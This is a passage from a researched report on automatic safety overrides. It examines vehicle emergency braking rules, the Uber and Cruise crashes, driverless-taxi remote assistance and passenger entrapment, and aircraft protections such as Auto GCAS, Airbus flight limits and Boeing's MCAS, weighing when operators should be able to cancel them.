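NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, counting collisions with both vehicles and pedestrians. Toyota, Volkswagen, the sports car maker Glickenhaus and the trade association petitioned for changes. In November 2024 the agency made some corrections but kept the no-contact requirement and the ban on an off-switch.

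The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the trade association, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court suspended the case the following month so that the new administration could review the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026, according to a Reuters report translated in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

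On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts it, though the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. The proposal would also clarify speed tolerances and add procedures for checking that cars detect their own faults. The announced changes do not include permission for an off-switch.

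The proposal reverses the agency's 2024 view that compliance by 2029 was practicable, which it had based partly on one inexpensive car that met the requirements without having been designed for them. The carmakers objected that even this car had not avoided contact in every run of the hardest test with another vehicle. In 2026 the agency reported that cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It warned in its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles. Safety advocates call the extension an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

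Most new cars already have some form of AEB. Twenty manufacturers that voluntarily committed in 2016 to fitting it had done so in at least 95% of their vehicles by late 2023. The delay would therefore mainly affect how well the system must work, including at night, and whether manufacturers can let drivers switch it off.

### Pedestrian crashes with and without the system

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates of cars with and without pedestrian AEB in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). Cars with the system had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and about 30% fewer that caused injuries. She found no reduction in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or while cars were turning.

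Those exceptions matter because about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a 27% reduction in crashes could mean a considerably smaller reduction in deaths. This is also why FMVSS 127 tests cars in near-darkness, and why carmakers find the standard hard to meet.

A much larger comparison in 2025 produced a smaller estimate. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. This group includes cyclists, whom many older systems could not recognize, so the two estimates are not fully comparable. Both comparisons are also observational. People who buy cars with more safety equipment may drive more carefully or in different places, although researchers try to adjust for this.

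High-visibility clothing can make the problem at night worse. In tests that IIHS published in 2025, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit a dummy wearing such clothing in more than 80% of runs. A Subaru Forester avoided it almost every time, so the problem was not inherent in the technology. Reflective strips help human drivers see people, but the Honda and Mazda apparently failed to recognize the resulting pattern of light as a person. Three models are too few to establish how common the weakness is, but roadside workers wear this clothing because they expect it to protect them.

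### Cars that brake for nothing

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Many drivers reported that it happened on motorways while driver assistance was controlling the speed, so not all the complaints are evidence about AEB. The same month, NHTSA opened a more relevant investigation into Honda's collision braking system, which it expanded in 2024 to about three million vehicles after reports of crashes and injuries.

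False braking has also occurred in heavier vehicles. Land Line reports 18 complaints about it in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have blamed other false activations on overpass shadows and guardrails in curves. The NHTSA investigation that began in May 2023 was still open in November 2026.

Complaints cannot show how often cars brake without cause, since many drivers never complain and some misread a justified stop. They do show that false braking can cause serious harm. A driver following closely may hit the braking car, often before its driver could cancel the braking. Better sensors would prevent more of these collisions than a faster way to cancel, and a test with more varied false targets would identify more of the systems prone to false braking before they reached the road.

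In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, predicted in 2024 that the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. The carmakers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the timing calculation supports part of their concern. To avoid contact at higher speeds with the same brakes, cars have to start braking earlier, when it is less certain that the pedestrian will step out.

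### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. (Driverless taxis, which carry no such person, come in the next section.)

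The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph (71 km/h) | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Lidar detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
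| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software treats her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software predicts that a bicycle will be fully in the car's path, and it suppresses braking |
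| 0.2 s | 40 mph | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph (63 km/h) | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It therefore treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane, though she was steadily crossing the road. These errors delayed its response by more than four seconds, far longer than the suppression that followed.

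### One second without braking

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the danger and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had adopted this delay because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and the car might have responded with violent manoeuvres.

Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With ordinary AEB, by contrast, hitting someone at 28 km/h instead of 50 counts as a success.

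The NTSB's speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. If it had started braking then, taking 0.2 seconds to build up brake force and then decelerating at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at roughly 32 km/h instead of 63. This rough estimate suggests that immediate braking would have improved her chances of surviving but would not have prevented the collision. The car could have avoided her only if the software had recognized her path earlier.

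The Volvo also had its own factory AEB, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber feared that the two sets of radar would interfere, and the car's brake controller could not prioritize between braking commands from two systems. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash with its system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. A manufacturer's simulation of its own product deserves some caution, but the result suggests that a production system would have responded better than Uber's experimental software.

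### The person behind the wheel

With hard braking suppressed and the factory system disabled, the operator was the last protection for a pedestrian like Herzberg. The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The car's alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

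The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

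Uber asked its operators to do long, uneventful monitoring, which people struggle with according to the Finnish research, and did little to check whether they could do it. The risk fell mainly on people outside the car, who had not agreed to the test. Human supervision may add protection to an automatic override, but the Tempe crash is strong evidence against replacing the override with supervision, especially when the designer delays both the alarm and the braking.

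The case is much weaker evidence for taking the cancel function away from drivers. The operator did not cancel the override. The company had disabled it before the trip began, and a rule against drivers cancelling it would not have prevented that. The operator was also watching television, so the case does not show how well an attentive, closely supervised operator would have done.

Uber was right to worry about violent braking for false obstacles, but it could have addressed this by driving more slowly or testing off public roads until the software improved. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression, let the software brake hard to reduce an impact and put a second person back in the car. It also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking active while its own software was driving.

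## Driverless taxis: passengers who cannot order the car to move

The Uber test car in Tempe had an operator who could take the wheel. A driverless taxi carries only passengers, who can choose the destination and call the company from a screen but cannot drive. If somebody stands in front of the car, it stops, and nobody on board can make it continue. Company staff can try to help remotely, and in some cars a police officer can get in and drive.

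### Remote advice and remote driving

With remote assistance, an employee gives the car information or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion. With remote driving, the employee controls the car directly over a video link. In February and March 2026, seven US companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of the truck company Aurora that its remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck.

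Waymo runs more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six US cities. When one of its cars meets an unclear situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path around the obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

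Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. Using it comes close to remote driving, but Waymo had done so only in training.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. If the car's software grants access, an employee can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The company does not say whether the car would still brake for a person while the employee is driving.

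Delay matters much more when a remote worker drives the car than when they only advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigative report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays.

| Who | Can they make the car move while somebody stands in front of it? |
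|---|---|
| Passenger | No |
| Waymo's remote assistant | No. The assistant can suggest a path, but the car should refuse an unsafe one |
| Tesla's remote operator | Unclear. The operator can drive the car, but Tesla has not described what happens if a person is in the way |
| Police officer | Yes, in a car with manual controls, after switching off the driving software |

Motional, another taxi developer, has the clearest rule. If its car detects an object in the planned path, it will not proceed, whatever the remote employee suggests. So neither the company's staff nor the passenger can cancel a stop for a person in the path.

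The companies all claim that their cars would reject dangerous advice from remote assistants. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it is much harder for it to check the assistant's answer to a question that its own software could not answer with confidence. The ability to reject advice is therefore better protection against driving into someone than against misreading a situation.

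None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the advice is wrong.

### People who block the car

On Saturday 28 September 2024, around 10 a.m., a man stepped in front of a Waymo stopped at a red light at Mission and Ninth streets in San Francisco. A second man joined him, and they pressed the passenger, Amina V., for her phone number. She filmed them and shouted at them to move. They left after several minutes, according to a San Francisco Standard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

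In The Autopian's *Creeps Block A Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*, Amina V. says the car stayed where it was after the people blocking it left, and began to drive only after she contacted support through the screen. It isn't clear whether the support staff got it moving or the car resumed by itself. Waymo asked whether she needed the police, and she said no. The company later offered her a free ride. SFist's *Woman in Driverless Waymo Harassed by Bros Wanting Her Phone Number* (2024) reports that a week earlier, vandals spent several minutes covering another Waymo in San Francisco with graffiti while a man sat inside.

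A more violent case followed in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them. They called the police and Waymo's support line. In *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, Fulop says Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be safe with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders cheering the man on distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

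A Waymo spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence" and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Fulop wanted the company to change its policy. On 9 May 2026, vandals smashed a Waymo while a passenger, Sherman Watson, was inside. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared for his life, according to the AI Incident Database.

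Waymo is probably right that such attacks are rare, though nobody has published a count. The company provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. If one trip in a million involved an attack like the one on Fulop, there would be about 20 a year, and the number would grow with the fleet.

### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping is the right response to most people who walk in front of a taxi. Waymo says its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. The company's figure covers the whole driving system, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from stopping for people. It also excludes attacks on stationary cars, like the one Fulop was in, because they are not crashes.

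The argument that a cancel button endangers bystanders without their consent is much weaker when the person near the car is attacking it, because he knows what he is standing next to and can walk away. But a car that drives off may also hit an innocent person in the crowd, and its software may be unable to tell an attacker from a person trying to help. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder That* adds that human drivers can rely on self-defence law when they endanger an attacker to escape, but it is unclear how those standards would apply to a machine.

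Driving away slowly would often achieve little, because an attacker could walk faster than a car moving at 2 mph (about 3 km/h). To get away from someone running at 3 m/s, the car would have to exceed 11 km/h while he was still within reach of the wheels. If he tripped while holding the door handle, the car could seriously injure him.

A narrower rule than the one Waymo described to Fulop is still possible. A person beside the car does not necessarily block its path. A remote assistant who can see every side of the car could be allowed to send it down a clear path even with somebody standing at the window, while the car could still override the command if anyone was in front of it. This would put the attacker at some risk, but less than driving at him would, and it would have given Fulop a chance to escape if the road ahead was clear. It would not have helped Amina V. while the men stood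 directly in front of the car.

Stopped cars can also endanger people who aren't passengers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, 1,593 Waymos stood still on the road for at least two minutes, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), which cites data that Waymo gave state regulators. People had to go and move 64 of them. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times that afternoon and repeatedly waited on hold.

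Each of those cars may have been safe where it stopped, but a street full of them can hold up an ambulance. Remote assistance is also least available when many cars need it at once. If 1,000 cars needed help at the same time, each of Waymo's roughly 70 assistants would have about 14 to handle.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

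The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which a driverless car moves to where it should be less of a danger, such as the side of the road. Companies use these manoeuvres when the software has a fault, the connection fails or the car has been in a collision. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, so pulling over is often safer than staying there.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Before the crash, the car's software had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After the impact, the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

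As a result, the software misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. The car then pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as its rules for side impacts required. This would have been sensible if another vehicle had scraped the taxi's door, because nobody would have been underneath.

No passenger, remote assistant or other person ordered the car to continue, so banning a cancel button would not have prevented the dragging. One automatic safety function stopped the car, and another set it moving again based on an incorrect assessment of the situation. In a factory, a manual reset guards against this by requiring someone to check that the danger zone is empty before the machine restarts.

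Exponent's findings are fairly trustworthy because they are unfavourable to the company that paid for them, but they are not the full record. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher who analysed the crash, notes that Cruise released Exponent's report with redactions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel separately investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

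California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One reason, as Cruise acknowledges, was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, which would have led anyone relying on that description to think the override had worked.

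In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Other companies still use automatic pull-overs. Waymo told Markey that when one of its cars detects a collision, staff should receive an alert within about 100 milliseconds, but the car will pull over whether or not they confirm it. Waymo does not explain in the letter how the car makes sure no one is underneath it before pulling over.

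A car that may have hit a person and has lost track of them should stay where it is until somebody has checked. Waiting for that check would add at least a few seconds, and a remote assistant might not be able to see under the car either. On a motorway, the delay could lead to a second crash. On a city street, where traffic is slower and pedestrians are common, the delay is worth accepting to avoid another dragging.

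### Taking out the brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to FMVSS 135, its brake standard for cars and light trucks. Vehicles designed never to have a human driver would no longer need a hand- or foot-operated brake, according to NHTSA's *FMVSS updates brake pedal requirements*. Driverless cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing rules.

All cars would still have to stop within the current distances. The current tests specify how hard a tester presses the pedal, between 65 and 500 newtons. For cars without a pedal, the manufacturer would specify another way to command the brakes, according to The Brake Report. These tests show that a car can stop on command from its software, but they do not test whether the software brakes when it should. NHTSA accepted comments on the proposal until 26 August 2026.

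NHTSA expects passengers to be able to stop the car but is "taking no position at this time" on how they should do it, according to a footnote quoted in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. A button could make the car brake at once, which would be dangerous in the middle of a motorway. It could instead make the car pull over, but that takes longer and depends on the same software that may have alarmed the passenger.

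Removing the pedals would make little difference to passengers like Fulop, since Waymo's software already prevents them from taking over, but it could make a large difference to the police. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, an officer had to move a Waymo manually. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then needed nearly a minute more, with Waymo's help, to switch off the driving software and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

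An officer could not drive a car with no pedals or steering wheel. Unless the manufacturer provided another way to move it on the spot, such as a portable control unit, the police would have to rely on remote staff or a tow truck. NHTSA should settle how such cars are to be moved before they become common, because emergency crews may need to move one when the phone network is overloaded.

### Police orders and delivery robots

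On 15 June 2026 a DoorDash food delivery robot, a model called Dot, drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where officers were investigating a possible weapons-related incident. They told the robot to turn around, but it continued towards their perimeter, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*. It was still there when they set off a flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with light and noise. Moritz reports in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* that nobody at the scene was operating the robot, so the police had to contact DoorDash, and a technician took it away by truck.

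A proximity override would not have solved this problem, because the police wanted the robot to leave. A robot that stopped for every officer might have stopped in the line of fire. To leave, it would have had to understand a spoken order or hand signal and recognize that it came from the police, since otherwise anyone could send it away by shouting at it.

California gives emergency services a way to direct driverless vehicles through their manufacturers. Under a state law, AB 1777, manufacturers have had to maintain a dedicated emergency phone line since 1 July 2026. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device so that emergency workers beside it can talk to a remote human operator. Officials can send the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message marking an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

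California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a 30-second response time for the two-way link, access to manual override systems for first responders, and annual updates to each company's plan for dealing with them. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

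The 30-second limit addresses the problem of calls left on hold during the power cut, provided that companies employ enough people to meet it when hundreds of cars stop at once. The two-minute limit applies only to the manufacturer's instruction, and a car in heavy traffic may take much longer to leave the area. If people are standing around the car, it may not be able to leave until they move or an officer drives it away.

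Emergency officials hold these powers, so a passenger under attack still has to call for help and wait. In Fulop's case, the police arrived only after the car had driven off.

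## Aircraft: what happens when pilots can and cannot overrule a protection

Aircraft protections respond to the ground or to the limits of safe flight, not to bystanders, so they are not proximity overrides. But they are the best-studied evidence on how much authority an automatic protection should have over its operator. Flight recorders often show, second by second, what the pilot commanded and what the software did instead. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its protection has to command a movement, as it does in the evasive robots.

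### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Since autumn 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which steers the jet away from the ground if the pilot does not. *Auto GCAS*, a page by co-developer Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pilots lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Others pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their brain, and a warning cannot help them.

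The system continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path meets the ground, the system first prompts the pilot to act, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's own magazine. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

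In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" three times over the radio, and a voice warning in the cockpit told him to pull up. Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, then recovered it less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

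A rough calculation shows why the system cannot wait for a pilot's decision. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 450 metres of height in a 5 g pull-out, not counting the height lost while it rolls upright. It also falls 177 metres for every second before the pull begins. If the system gave the pilot one more second to confirm or cancel, it would have to act 177 metres higher and would interrupt many low passes that the pilot had under control.

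The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The first means that the system must not throw the aircraft out of control or exceed what the jet and the pilot can withstand. The second means that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, ranks third. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) add that the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. It also runs hardware and software checks before requesting a manoeuvre.

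Pilots can overrule it. Under the expected-harm model, this cancel function has two advantages over a button in a loader's cab. False triggers are rarer because the system waits so long to act, and a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot cancel a real one. However, a disoriented pilot could still cancel a real trigger, perhaps with complete confidence.

### Thirteen pilots and a long wait

The system was working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data on disorientation accidents. Shapiro reports that in 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the figures left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. After he added the hours, the figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic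 pull-ups without a failure.

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave that count when she announced a contract for Israel's F-16s, as reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li gave the same numbers in 2023, so the count may not include later saves. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, and it has already passed that number.

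Counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. The Arizona student's instructor learned only from the recording of the cockpit display whether the pilot or the software had pulled up. But since the system waits until a pilot would normally have acted, most of the pilots it is credited with saving probably would have died without it. AFRL, the laboratory that helped to develop the system, makes the larger claim in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. The saves alone cannot establish that percentage, because it also depends on the crashes the system failed to prevent.

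Unnecessary interventions could undo much of this. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that they disrupt pilots' work and weaken their trust in the system. In a study that Hobbs and Li cite, one pilot said a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off. Factory workers bypass safeguards for similar reasons. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), which evaluated a NASA version for light aircraft, therefore measured nuisance as well as protection.

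A sister system prevents collisions between aircraft, but like the tags that miners wear, it has a weakness, because it depends on the other aircraft transmitting its position. AFRL demonstrated a combined ground and air version in flight tests in 2017, but the jets lacked the fast, encrypted data link that the Air Force needed to put it into service.

### Limits that an Airbus pilot cannot exceed

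On Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards, the sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the nose from pitching up by more than about 30 degrees and the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because above a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. This system of limits is a safety filter in the sense used for robots, and the stick has no button to suspend it.

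The A320's stall protection lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back and get the most lift the wing can safely give. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the captain did this just before landing on the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that the protection let him do so without risking a stall, but also found that the software had softened his last nose-up commands, which may have made the impact harder. All 155 people on board survived.

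If the computers detect that their data may be unreliable, they remove some of these limits. That prevents a protection from acting on bad readings, but it returns full authority to pilots who may not be ready for it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the stall protection switched off, and the crew pulled the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing 228 people.

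### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, by contrast, the flight control computers of a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth acted on data they should have rejected. One of the aircraft's three air data units began to send false readings, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the computers could ignore a single spike by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second spike as real if it was present just after that interval. They then registered this as an approaching stall and pushed the aircraft's nose down.

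The crew had about two minutes between the first fault and the first dive. The autopilot had disconnected and the captain was flying by hand amid a stream of warnings, but none indicated that the stall protection was about to act on false data. He pulled back as soon as the nose dropped. The aircraft did not respond at first, but did so within about two seconds. It lost 650 feet (200 metres) before he recovered from the dive. Less than three minutes later it dived again, losing 400 feet. The captain diverted to the nearest suitable airfield and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

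At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many were hurt because they were not strapped in and hit the ceiling. The investigators knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus changed the software and gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit.

Redundancy did not protect the passengers in this case, even though two of the three units were working correctly. Redundancy failed differently on a Lufthansa A321 in November 2014, when two of three angle-of-attack sensors froze at the same value and the computers rejected the third, which was right. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet against the crew's commands. The crew held it level by pulling on the stick, and after consulting technicians on the ground they switched off an air data unit, which removed the protection. They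 had time to work this out because the aircraft was high and pulling on the stick was enough to counteract the fault.

### MCAS and the two MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at high angles of attack they tend to lift its nose. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like the older models. When a sensor reported a high angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

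A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the control column's electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the reading was still high. Pulling the column back, which stops the automatic trim on older 737s, did not stop MCAS. To shut it off, the crew had to flip two cutout switches between the seats and then move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

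On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that neither the pilots' manuals nor their training had mentioned MCAS. The false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shook his control column, and triggered alerts about speed and altitude. He countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

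Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, which showed that the fault was survivable. But they did not record in the log that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know this.

The pilots of the second aircraft had been told about the cutout procedure, which Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, circulated after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa, and the crew flipped the cutout switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation. By then the nose was too far down. The engines were still at take-off power, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently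 switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off and less than four minutes after MCAS first acted. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's role. It said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, including reducing thrust. The two positions are compatible. In 2019 the NTSB had found that Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS fault left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond more quickly and calmly than either crew could.

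### Authority on paper and in practice

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite the MAX in support of a general claim that systems must always allow the user to override them. The crashes are weaker support for this than they look. Both crews had a permitted way to switch MCAS off, whereas the Qantas captain had no immediate way to overrule his aircraft, and everyone on board survived. The difference lies largely in what each system could do with a false reading and in how easily the crew could get out of it:

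| Protection | Check on its data | Limit on its effect | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Hardware and software checks | One pull-up, then control returns to the pilot | Pilot override |
| Airbus stall protection | Compares three sensors, but two wrong ones can outvote the third | Acts while the computers accept the false reading | Switching off air data units |
| MCAS as first sold | None against the second sensor | Could repeat until the nose was fully down | Cutout switches, then a wheel that may be too stiff to turn |
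| MCAS since November 2020 | Compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree | Acts once per event | Pulling back on the column is enough, and the cutout switches remain |

The last row shows what the FAA required before the MAX could fly again in the United States. Boeing kept the automatic function without adding a new cancel button for pilots, but made false triggers less likely and limited the damage they could do. Pilots now train for the fault in a simulator. These changes address the causes more directly than any rule about who has final authority. There have been too few accidents to establish how much each change contributes, but a mining truck designer could adopt the same measures whether or not the driver gets a cancel button.

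### Why a pilot is a poor model for a loader driver

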